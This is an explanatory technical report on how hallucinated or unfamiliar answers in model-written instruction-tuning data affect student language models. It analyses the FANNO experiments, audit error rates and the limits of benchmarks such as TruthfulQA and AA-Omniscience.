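# Hallucinated answers in instruction-tuning data and their effect on language models

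## What instruction tuning is and how a training answer can be wrong

Instruction tuning is a stage in building an AI assistant. Developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on pairs of instructions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text. Many papers call this stage supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People wrote many of the early answers, but now another language model, called the teacher, often writes them for the model being trained, called the student. Teachers make mistakes and fabricate information, so the data contains hallucinated answers, which state something invented that is either false or unsupported by the document the answer should be based on. Researchers disagree about whether such answers harm the student, partly because an answer can be wrong in more than one way.

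### The training objective

A language model is first pretrained on a huge corpus of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. The result is a base model, which has a good command of language and a large store of facts but no settled habit of answering. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because questions often come in lists, whereas an instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

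Instruction tuning keeps this objective and changes the text. Each training record consists of a prompt and an answer, and developers usually count only the answer's tokens. For one record, the loss that Sebastian Raschka describes, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

where q is the prompt, a_1 to a_n are the answer's n tokens in order, and p_θ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to a token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. In words, the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, divided by their number. The prompt still shapes every prediction, but the student does not have to reproduce it. A false sentence in the question, or in a document attached to it, is therefore not itself a target. A false sentence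 in the answer is.

Suppose the student gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 where the city's name should come. If the training answer has "Paris" there, the loss on that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the training answer has "Lyon" instead, and the student gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9, and training will reduce it by raising the probability of "Lyon". The loss depends only on the probability the student gives to the teacher's wording, so training rewards imitating that wording whether or not it is true.

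The formula does, however, depend on how unexpected a token is to the model. For each candidate token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score equals the token's current probability, minus one if the token is the one in the training answer. If that token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the correction to its score has a size of 0.1. If it is "Lyon", with a probability of 0.001, the correction is almost 1. The correction is therefore largest for the training tokens the model least expected, whether they were unexpected because they are false or because they are true but obscure.

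### Factuality, faithfulness and familiarity

Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the supplied document or context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article. It is also false, and the two faults coincide so often that they are easy to confuse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction but defines faithfulness more broadly, so that an output is also unfaithful if it conflicts with the user's instructions or the model's own earlier text. The narrow sense, agreement with a supplied document, is the useful one for training answers.

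An answer is familiar if the student could already produce its content before fine-tuning. Unlike the other two properties, familiarity depends on the student as well as the answer, so the same answer can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) uses "unfamiliar" for examples that introduce concepts outside the base model's knowledge.

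Familiarity is also hard to measure. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a 2023 set of model-written instructions and answers. The facts in Alpaca appear within ordinary sentences, so a second language model first had to identify the examples that contained factual knowledge and then extract each fact as a subject, a relation and an object.

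An invented example shows how the three properties can occur separately. The lighthouse in the fictional town of Port Ellery opened in 1874. A parish history gives the correct year, but a tourist guidebook has a misprint, 1891. The question is "In what year did the Port Ellery lighthouse open?" The student sees only the question, regardless of what text the teacher was given, and different students were pretrained on different text.

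| Training answer | Teacher's basis | True? | Faithful? | Familiar to the student? | What the student practises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | Parish history | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stating a fact it can already produce |
| 1874 | Parish history | Yes | Yes | No | Stating a year it had no means of knowing |
| 1891 | Guidebook | No | Yes | No | Repeating the misprint |
| 1874 | Guidebook | Yes | No | Yes | Stating a fact it can already produce, although the teacher departed from its document |
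| 1891 | Parish history | No | No | No | Stating the teacher's misreading |
| 1891 | Memory | No | No document | No | Stating the teacher's guess |
| 1891 | Memory | No | No document | Yes | Repeating an error it already makes |

The true answer that the student could not have known passes every check on the data, yet training on it should teach the student whatever habit a false answer would. For a student with no information about Port Ellery, 1874 and 1891 are about equally improbable, so the loss and the correction are about the same for either year. The guidebook answer matches its document but is false, although the teacher invented nothing. A hallucinated answer may also happen to be true. If the teacher, working from the parish history, adds that the tower is granite, and the history does not mention the stone, the detail is unsupported even if the tower is granite.

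Much depends on the assumption that the student is given only the question. If the prompt also includes the parish history, a student that knows nothing about Port Ellery can copy the year from it, so the record trains the student to find answers in the prompt. Without the history, the student has to recall the year.

### How hallucinated answers get into the data

The people or models that write training answers work under different rules. Some answer every question from memory, some may say they don't know, some must use only the information in a given document, and some may add to what the document says. Answers can contain errors under any of these rules.

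A teacher that answers from memory will sooner or later answer beyond its knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining alone leads to this, even on text without a single error. Their argument turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of generated errors then satisfies

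$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. The fraction is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier has no way to judge a birthday it did not learn from the training text, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

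Later training doesn't necessarily fix this. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Newer teacher models have learned more facts, but the same argument applies to facts that are rare in their training text.

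Badly made questions can also lead a model to invent answers. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes 2,676 conversations of study-abroad advice that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, generated from templates with randomly chosen values. One question was about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, and Gemini gave entry requirements for it even though no such programme exists. Every conversation passed the format check, and none of the five validation scripts checked facts.

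*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024), a study of errors in instruction data, includes an example in which the instruction is to identify a bird, but there is only a placeholder where the picture should be. The answer given is "Western Great Egret".

The second way a training answer can cause hallucination is harder to notice, because the answer may be true. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave the example of an annotator who is asked for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and correctly writes "Solo". Schulman argued that if the student's pretraining text never contained that fact, the example trains the student to answer without having the information. Annotators don't know which facts a given student has learned, and a teacher model doesn't have that information either, so Schulman expected a small model trained on ChatGPT's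 output to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that the student may memorise just that question and answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The student may also learn to copy the teacher's "I don't know" on a question it could have answered. Goldberg had no experimental evidence for these arguments at the time. If they are right, part of the problem is a mismatch between the data and what the student knows, which fact-checking the data cannot detect.

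The third route begins with a remedy for answers written from a model's memory. *DoG-Instruct* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had a model turn human-written documents into instructions and answers, so that the content would come from the documents. But developers often drop the document once the answer is written. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project to build open medical models, gave a generator one clinical guideline at a time and asked for ten exam questions based only on it, with the reasoning written out "without mentioning the guideline". The student model is therefore trained on a confident recommendation that doesn't include which institution issued it or for what setting.

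Removing the source can also hide a misunderstanding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes pretraining data that included question-answer pairs from a search system. It reports that an ambiguous query or an irrelevant search result could yield an answer to a question the user had not meant. A reader with the search results could see why the answer did not fit the question, but the student sees only the question and the answer.

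### Measured error rates

Recent audits of model-written training data often find that around one answer in ten is faulty, and more where the teacher model was weak, though the audits do not all count the same things as faults.

The highest figure comes from the study-abroad data. Hosen drew 40 training answers at random, had a language model judge them, and linked each contested claim to an outside source. Eleven answers (27.5%, 95% interval 16% to 43%) contained a clear falsehood or fabrication. Including errors of medium confidence, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the count to 16 (40%, 95% interval 26% to 55%). The true rate could be higher or lower, because only one model judged the answers and no person reviewed its verdicts. The answers also came from an old model responding to partly incoherent questions, so the rate is a poor guide to what a current teacher would produce.

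Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a clinician read 60 items from an early version of their corpus, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the teacher. The clinician found factual errors in six items (10%, with an interval of 5% to 20%) and ambiguous questions in ten, and rejected ten items overall. Two language models then judged the same items. Each caught three of the six factual errors and one of the four items the clinician had marked as hallucinated.

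That result should lower confidence in any audit that relies on automated judges, including the same team's larger audit of 200 items from each part of the corpus. In that audit, the two judges flagged factual errors in 14% and 13% of the guideline questions, but in 26% and 8% of the invented patient cases.

The team also used a cruder filter for multiple-choice questions. The teacher got eight attempts to reach the recorded answer, and the team dropped the question if every attempt failed. This removed 7.7% of 180,725 questions whose recorded answer came from a model. The teacher also missed 8.4% of the questions that people had labelled, so the filter may have dropped many questions because the teacher could not answer them, and the 7.7% should not be read as an error rate for the recorded answers.

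Programming answers can be judged more firmly, since a solution either works or does not. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 synthetic tasks by hand and found a wrong reference solution in 12.7% of them, even though its pipeline had already tested candidate solutions against generated tests. When automated checks fail, they may do so by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones. *QUEST* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic research tasks, compared 110 verdicts from its checking programs with human verdicts. The programs erred twice, both times by accepting a wrong answer.

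Few of these audits include ordinary human text for comparison. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) does, but for pretraining documents rather than instruction data. Factual errors appeared in 1.81% of the real documents, 15.09% of the synthetic documents from a smaller run, and 8.65% of those from a larger run, whose generator was trained on more real text. About a third of the documents in each group made no claim that could be true or false, so the error rates among the remaining documents were about 1.5 times as high.

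## Direct, cautious, document-faithful and adaptive answers compared

An error rate describes the training data, so measuring how the errors affect a student model requires training one. In a small experiment, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FANNO*, had one teacher model answer the same instructions under four different rules, then trained a student on each set of answers. The students trained on answers from the teacher's memory scored higher than those trained on answers from documents, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that truthfulness matters less for bringing out a model's abilities. However, almost all of the difference comes from one benchmark, and they did not count the errors in any of the answers.

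Direct answers come from the teacher's memory, whether right or wrong. Cautious answers also come from memory, but the teacher may say it does not know. Document-faithful answers use only a supplied document, while adaptive answers use whatever is relevant in the document and may add other information.

### From web pages to training records

FANNO, short for Free Annotator, is a procedure for making instruction data without human-written examples or paid models. The 2024 experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the teacher. Zhu and colleagues started with the first 500,000 documents of a large collection of web text. The teacher filtered out garbled text, advertisements and private information, and a clustering step removed some of the documents on similar subjects, leaving about 30,000 documents.

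The teacher then wrote instructions. For each of 200 documents, it received every combination of a set of tags for difficulty and type of task, and this produced about 1,000 seed instructions. The prompt warned the teacher that whoever answered would not see the document, so the instruction could not refer to it. To make more instructions, the teacher read a new document along with five earlier instructions, labelled as counterexamples, and had to write something different from all of them. The pipeline chose the counterexamples by their score on

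$$\mathrm{UCB}(s) = \bar{x}_s + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_s}}$$

where x̄_s is the average quality of instruction s, N is the number of rounds so far, n_s is the number of times the pipeline has already chosen s, and C is a constant. The first term favours good instructions, and the second favours instructions that the pipeline has seldom used. Zhu and colleagues took an instruction's length as the measure of its quality, a shortcut they call "rather crude" in their list of limitations. It pushes the collection towards long and demanding requests.

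In the last stage the teacher answered each instruction twice, once from memory and once with documents, and chose the better answer by scoring both from 1 to 5. A top score requires an answer that is expert, well written and focused on the user's request. No level of the scale mentions false statements. The scoring prompt leaves out the document, so the teacher could not check an answer against it. A fluent but made-up answer could therefore outscore a plain one that the document supports. The finished dataset has 16,000 records.

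### Scores for the four styles

To compare the styles, Zhu and colleagues took about 1,000 expert-level instructions from this dataset. Expert-level requests, the top of a three-level scale, need specialised knowledge and careful thought. Examples include designing exercises on the conditional tense for advanced French learners, speeding up a WordPress site and planning a charity gala menu around natural sweeteners. The answers are mostly advice, which gives the teacher model fewer chances to invent a date or a name than closed-book questions would, so the experiment is a mild test of hallucinated answers.

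The paper prints only two answering prompts for the four styles. One contains only the question, and the other adds a field for a document. Both describe the teacher as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, tell it to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense, and ask it not to "share false information" when it does not know the answer. If the direct answers came from the printed prompt, the teacher was about as free to decline as it was for the cautious answers. The printed document prompt does not restrict the teacher to the document, so it fits the adaptive rule better than the document-faithful one. The wording that separated the four styles is therefore uncertain.

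The paper also does not name the student model for this comparison, but it was almost certainly LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. The four tuned versions scored between 45.56 and 45.88 on MMLU, one of the benchmarks, close to LLaMA-2-7B's score of 45.80 before any tuning. The paper's other student model, Mistral-7B, scored 62.42 before tuning.

All four benchmarks are multiple-choice. ARC has school science questions, HellaSwag has passages that need a sensible continuation, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column below, which the paper does not give, is the average without TruthfulQA.

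| Training answers | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-2-7B before tuning) | 54.10 | 78.71 | 45.80 | 38.96 | 54.39 | 59.54 |
| Direct | 54.86 | 79.33 | 45.56 | 47.40 | 56.79 | 59.92 |
| Cautious | 54.44 | 79.17 | 45.88 | 47.29 | 56.69 | 59.83 |
| Document-faithful | 55.03 | 78.63 | 45.66 | 42.82 | 55.54 | 59.77 |
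| Adaptive | 55.63 | 78.71 | 45.86 | 42.76 | 55.74 | 60.07 |

(The paper prints 50.76 as the untuned model's average, but the four scores it lists average 54.39.)

Direct answers beat document-faithful answers by 1.25 points on the full average, and TruthfulQA accounts for 91% of that lead. Direct answers also beat adaptive answers by 1.05 points, but TruthfulQA alone adds 1.16 points to their lead, so the other three benchmarks together slightly favour adaptive answers. Adaptive answers come first only on ARC, while direct answers lead on HellaSwag and cautious answers lead on MMLU by 0.02 points.

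Instruction tuning hardly changes scores on those three benchmarks. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 59.5 on them before tuning, and so did Meta's chat version, which had far more training of this kind. The four students range from 59.8 to 60.1, too narrow a range to rank the styles. ARC's test set has 1,172 questions, so a score near 55 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the highest and lowest ARC scores here are only 1.2 points apart. The error on the difference between two students is smaller if they answer the same questions, but random variation in training adds to it. Zhu and colleagues report one score per style, with no repeated runs or error bars.

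The TruthfulQA gap is less likely to be noise. The two students trained on answers from memory scored about 0.1 points apart, as did the two trained on answers from documents, but the first pair scored about 4.5 points higher than the second. All four scored higher than the untuned model, so the students trained on answers from documents still improved, but by less.

### The ablation

The same paper includes an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace parts of a system to see what each contributes. Several variants change the source of the answers.

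| Version of the pipeline | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions, answers without documents | 54.44 | 78.66 | 44.69 | 46.02 | 55.95 |
| The same, with document filtering | 55.46 | 78.51 | 46.00 | 45.85 | 56.44 |
| Improved instructions, answers from the original document | 55.46 | 78.31 | 44.99 | 45.68 | 56.11 |
| Improved instructions, answers with a small Wikipedia collection | 55.29 | 78.41 | 45.80 | 45.37 | 56.22 |
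| Improved instructions, answers with a larger Wikipedia collection | 55.03 | 78.46 | 47.02 | 46.26 | 56.69 |
| Full pipeline | 55.63 | 79.45 | 46.84 | 51.01 | 58.23 |

The full pipeline scored 51.01 on TruthfulQA, about five points above the variants that used documents. This gap is close to the one in the four-style comparison, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance in one training run. On the other three benchmarks, the full pipeline averaged 60.6, against 59.6 to 60.2 for the document variants, so most of its advantage again comes from TruthfulQA. The version with the larger Wikipedia collection had the highest MMLU score.

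The source of the answers in the full pipeline is less clear. If the teacher chose between two answers to each instruction, as the 2024 description says, some of the chosen answers may have come from documents, but the paper does not report how many. Its discussion of the ablation credits only the teacher's direct generation. Its results section instead attributes the high TruthfulQA score to retrieved text and the teacher's self-assessment, although the variants with retrieved text scored about five points lower.

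The top two rows complicate any explanation based on documents. The teacher answered without a document in both, yet the student scored only about 46 on TruthfulQA, no better than the students trained on document-based answers. A variant with some of the improvements to the instructions scored 50.19, so changing the questions moved the score by over four points, about as much as changing the source of the answers did. A high TruthfulQA score alone does not show that one set of training answers is more truthful, or that untruthful answers did no harm.

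### Whether truthfulness matters less

Zhu and colleagues discuss the four styles under the heading "Truthfulness is Less Important for Capability Activation". "Activation" refers to the idea that instruction tuning brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. They are more cautious in the text, where they note that the direct answers gave the better scores despite containing many hallucinations, and suggest that consistent, human-like answers might improve a model even when they are partly false.

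The argument depends on the direct answers being less truthful than the document-based ones, but the paper does not measure this. It describes the hallucinations in the direct answers as substantial but gives no rate for them and no figure for the other three styles. Document-based answers can also be wrong. They may well have contained fewer made-up claims, but the difference could have been small when the request was for a menu or a lesson plan.

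The styles also differ in more than truthfulness. A teacher limited to a web page will probably write a different kind of answer from one that can use everything it has learned, and the page may not cover the request, because the pipeline encouraged instructions that moved away from their source. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, scored 66.79 on TruthfulQA, far above any of the students. Its answers from memory are closer to its usual way of answering than those tied to a document, so a student trained on them could gain on TruthfulQA by imitating how the teacher answers, despite the errors in those answers.

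The closest Zhu and colleagues come to a direct test of truthfulness is a comparison of two public datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and a cleaned version of it, whose editors tried to remove hallucinated answers along with other faults such as merged instructions. Cleaning barely changed the TruthfulQA score for LLaMA-2-7B, from 51.02 to 50.53, but raised it for Mistral-7B from 43.98 to 52.00. Because the cleaning fixed several kinds of fault at once, neither result isolates the effect of hallucination. A direct test would take one set of answers, correct the false statements while leaving the wording and length otherwise unchanged, and train one student on each version.

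The benchmarks also limit the conclusion. They were all multiple-choice, so the experiment could not show whether the students had learned to make things up when writing answers. No test checked whether a student kept to a supplied document, a skill that document-faithful answers might teach if the document stays in the prompt.

Multiple-choice TruthfulQA is doubtful even as a measure of factuality. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that over 200 of the answers marked wrong for one large Llama model, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that a model trained on factually correct answers got the best scores when it wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, but did less well on the multiple-choice version. Training on a particular style of answer could therefore lower the student's multiple-choice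 score without making what it writes less truthful.

In this experiment, training on about 1,000 answers with an unknown number of errors did not lower a small model's average score over these four tests, although a few individual scores on HellaSwag and MMLU fell by up to a quarter of a point. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark that decided the ranking, even the weakest of the four student models scored higher (42.76) than LLaMA-2-7B trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-picked examples (41.32).

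### The published version and results from other teams

The conference paper, *FANNO* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), drops the four-style comparison table and the claim that truthfulness is less important, without giving a reason. It keeps most of the ablation's numbers but changes some of the descriptions. The full pipeline's score of 51.01 is now attributed to answers that the teacher wrote without any document, and the teacher is a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The student is LLaMA-2-7B, as the 2024 scores suggest. Under the new description, the ablation is a fairly clean comparison of answers from memory with answers from documents, but it still has one run per variant and no count of errors.

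The new version still recommends leaving documents out when the teacher writes its answers, because they might conflict with what the model has learned. Its main experiments use newer models and a different test, in which GPT-4o picks the better of two answers. With the same teacher, Llama-3-8B had a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 30.13% when trained on FANNO data and 2.51% when trained on data from Genie, a method that builds questions and answers around supplied text. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their answers, and GPT-4o's preference is not a fact-check, so the comparison is better evidence of which answers a judge prefers than of which are true.

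The limitations listed in both versions are in tension with the 2024 claim. Zhu and colleagues still write that answers not based entirely on the document introduce hallucinations into the training data, and that the teacher should rely more on its context to improve factual consistency. They also note that the results are sensitive to the choice of teacher and prompts. The ranking of the four styles comes from a single teacher, and nobody has shown that it would hold for a stronger one.

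*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did measure factuality, and its result agrees with FANNO's, at least for one narrow task. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to write short biographies and scored the share of correct facts in them. Biographies that the untuned model wrote with the help of retrieved documents scored 55.4, and those it wrote from memory scored 39.1. Yet the model trained on the more accurate biographies scored slightly lower than the one trained on the less accurate ones, at 35.7 against 37.9. The researchers attributed this to facts in the retrieved documents that the model had not known, which is a different explanation from the idea that truth hardly matters.

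A newer result goes against FANNO's ranking. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made training data for the humanities and social sciences and gave the teacher the source document while it answered. The teacher could depart from the document where the instruction required it, so these were adaptive answers. Adding this step raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer student of similar size, from 55.22 to 57.84 over eight groups of tests. Most of the gain came from instruction following (up 9.0 points) and reading comprehension (up 7.8). World knowledge fell by 0.4 points, and none of the groups measured hallucination.

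The two pipelines connect documents to questions differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues wrote each instruction so that the document would be a suitable answer to it, and discarded the pairs that failed a check of this match. FANNO used the document only as a starting point for the question. A teacher model can use a relevant source to add detail, but if it must stick to a page that barely relates to the request, it has little material for an answer.

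## What the benchmarks measure and what they miss

FANNO ranked the four answer styles by multiple-choice scores, FLAME based its result on fact-checked biographies, and HSS-Synth used groups of tests that left out hallucination. Because these tests measure different things, a student model can improve on one and get worse on another. Some of the disagreement about hallucinated training answers therefore comes from the choice of test.

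### Multiple-choice tests of knowledge

Tests such as ARC and MMLU, as FANNO used them, score the model by the probabilities it assigns to the given options, without having it write an answer. For an ARC-style question, such as the invented example "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" with the options Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter, the testing software gives the model the question followed by each option in turn. It counts the option whose tokens are most probable as the model's choice, usually after adjusting for length. For MMLU, it compares the probabilities of the letters A to D.

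A likelihood test scores only how the model ranks the given options by probability. If the model gives the correct answer, "Mercury", a probability of 0.02 and each of the other three options less, it gets full marks, even though it would begin with a different word 98% of the time when sampling its own answer. The test can therefore show whether instruction tuning has damaged the model's stored knowledge. It cannot detect invented answers, because it supplies all the wrong answers itself, and it gives the model no way to decline to answer.

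Multiple-choice options can also reveal the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 87% on HellaSwag, compared with 25% for guessing on either benchmark. They add that a model that sees the question will not necessarily rely on such clues.

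### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA accounts for nearly all of FANNO's gap between answers from memory and answers from documents. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to test for one kind of error, the imitative falsehood, which a model learns because people often write it. For example, when asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

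TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 based on what they had learned about which questions misled it.

In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes a sentence and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. The judges also record whether the answer is informative. The best GPT-3 set-up was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

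The multiple-choice version uses the same questions with fixed lists of true answers T and false answers F. The score for a question q is

$$s(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T \cup F} p(a \mid q)}$$

where p(a | q) is the probability the model gives to the whole answer a. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. No question is simply right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues followed the set-up of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that used this formula, so the 47.40 for direct answers almost certainly means that true answers received 47.4% of the listed answers' probability on average.

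### Shortcuts in the answers

One multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA offers one true answer and several false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could often pick out the true answer with the question hidden, because many of the false options are paraphrases of each other. For example, a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has three options about drugs and a fourth about the loss of innocence in children. "Smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer, and the fourth option differs from the rest. On a sample of 256 questions, rules like these could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy. A working version reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

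TruthfulQA's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that these tricks require the model to see all the options together. The original scoring method presents each answer separately, so the model has nothing to compare it with. FANNO's scoring also presents answers separately, so the odd-one-out trick does not explain the gap between its students. TruthfulQA's creators still released a new version with two options per question, in which the false answer resembles the true one in format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tried did better on the new version than the old, which suggests that the extra options had not been helping much.

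The wording of the answers is a more serious problem for FANNO. On the new two-option version, Chandak and colleagues' question-blind classifier was right 83% of the time. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) got 68.9% with a much cruder method that uses only six surface features, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Negation matters most. According to the project's University of Utah web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues explain that the questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no".

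Scoring answers one at a time does not remove this difference. A student model that has learned to open with a correction will tend to assign higher probability to answers that open with one, so it could score higher on many questions without learning any facts. FANNO's teacher may have opened with corrections more often when writing from memory than when given a web page, but Zhu and colleagues did not check.

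### What a gain of 4.6 points can show

The student trained on direct answers scored 47.40 on TruthfulQA and the one trained on adaptive answers scored 42.76, a difference of about 4.6 points. To see how large this gap is, suppose that every question had one true and one false answer and that each student split its probability between them according to its average score. The odds of the true answer would be 0.90 for the direct student and 0.75 for the adaptive one, a ratio of about 1.21. If the true answer were ten tokens long, making each token 1.9% more probable would produce this difference, and the false answer would still be more probable than the true one. Real questions vary much more than this, but the example shows that the score can rise without changing which answer is more probable.

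TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, or gives the correct answer. Such a belief appears many times in pretraining text, often alongside the correction. A model that invents the opening year of an obscure lighthouse makes a different kind of error, because it has no common belief to repeat. Training on made-up answers could plausibly encourage this second kind of error while leaving the first unchanged, or even reducing it. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score on their test does not show that a model is equally truthful on other tasks, and that the test does not cover long answers.

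Lin and colleagues also asked two outside researchers to check the benchmark, and they disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreements were the checkers' own mistakes, and argued that the rest did not affect their conclusions because the differences between models were generally larger. A gap of 4.6 points is smaller than the rate of disagreement. The FANNO result is reasonable evidence that the source of the training answers changed which stock answers the student model rated as likely, but it is almost no evidence about how often the model makes things up.

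### Closed-book questions and long answers

A closed-book test requires the model to produce the fact itself. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) made 6,000 such questions from authoritative sources in fields including law, health and engineering. One question is about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and its reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The instructions tell the model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, and a second model grades the replies.

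If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%.

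Models have since learned many more of these facts, but higher accuracy still does not always come with a lower hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the test, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the accuracy record from 65.4%, set by Claude Fable 5, to 67.2%. Its hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions, which cancelled out the effect of the accuracy gain on the index. An update in October removed questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, well below the 68% for Fable 5.1, whose index is 46. A comparison of training answers that reported only accuracy would not show such differences.

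Short questions do not show how accurate a model is when it writes several paragraphs. To score long answers, researchers split the text into separate claims and check each one against a reference. Suppose a model writes that the Port Ellery lighthouse "opened in 1874, is built of granite and has a red lamp". If the reference supports the year and the granite but lists the lamp as white, the answer scores two out of three. *FLAME* scores biographies this way. A model can raise its score by saying less, since two correct claims out of two give 100% while nineteen out of twenty give 95%. Researchers should therefore report the number of correct claims along with the percentage. The scorer can also count a true claim as unsupported if the reference is incomplete.

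### Faithfulness and the Hallucinations Leaderboard

Tests of faithfulness give the model a document and check whether its answers keep to it. NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. For example, a passage that correctly gave Paris as the host of the 1900 Olympics might now give Toronto. If the question is which city hosted the games, the faithful answer is "Toronto", and a model that answers "Paris" has relied on its memory. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and the model should decline to answer them.

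*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 existing tests into a faithfulness score and a factuality score. It compared seven tuned models with their base models.

| Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Vicuna-7B (from Llama-2-7B) | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
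| Zephyr-7B (from Mistral-7B) | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 (from Mistral-7B) | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

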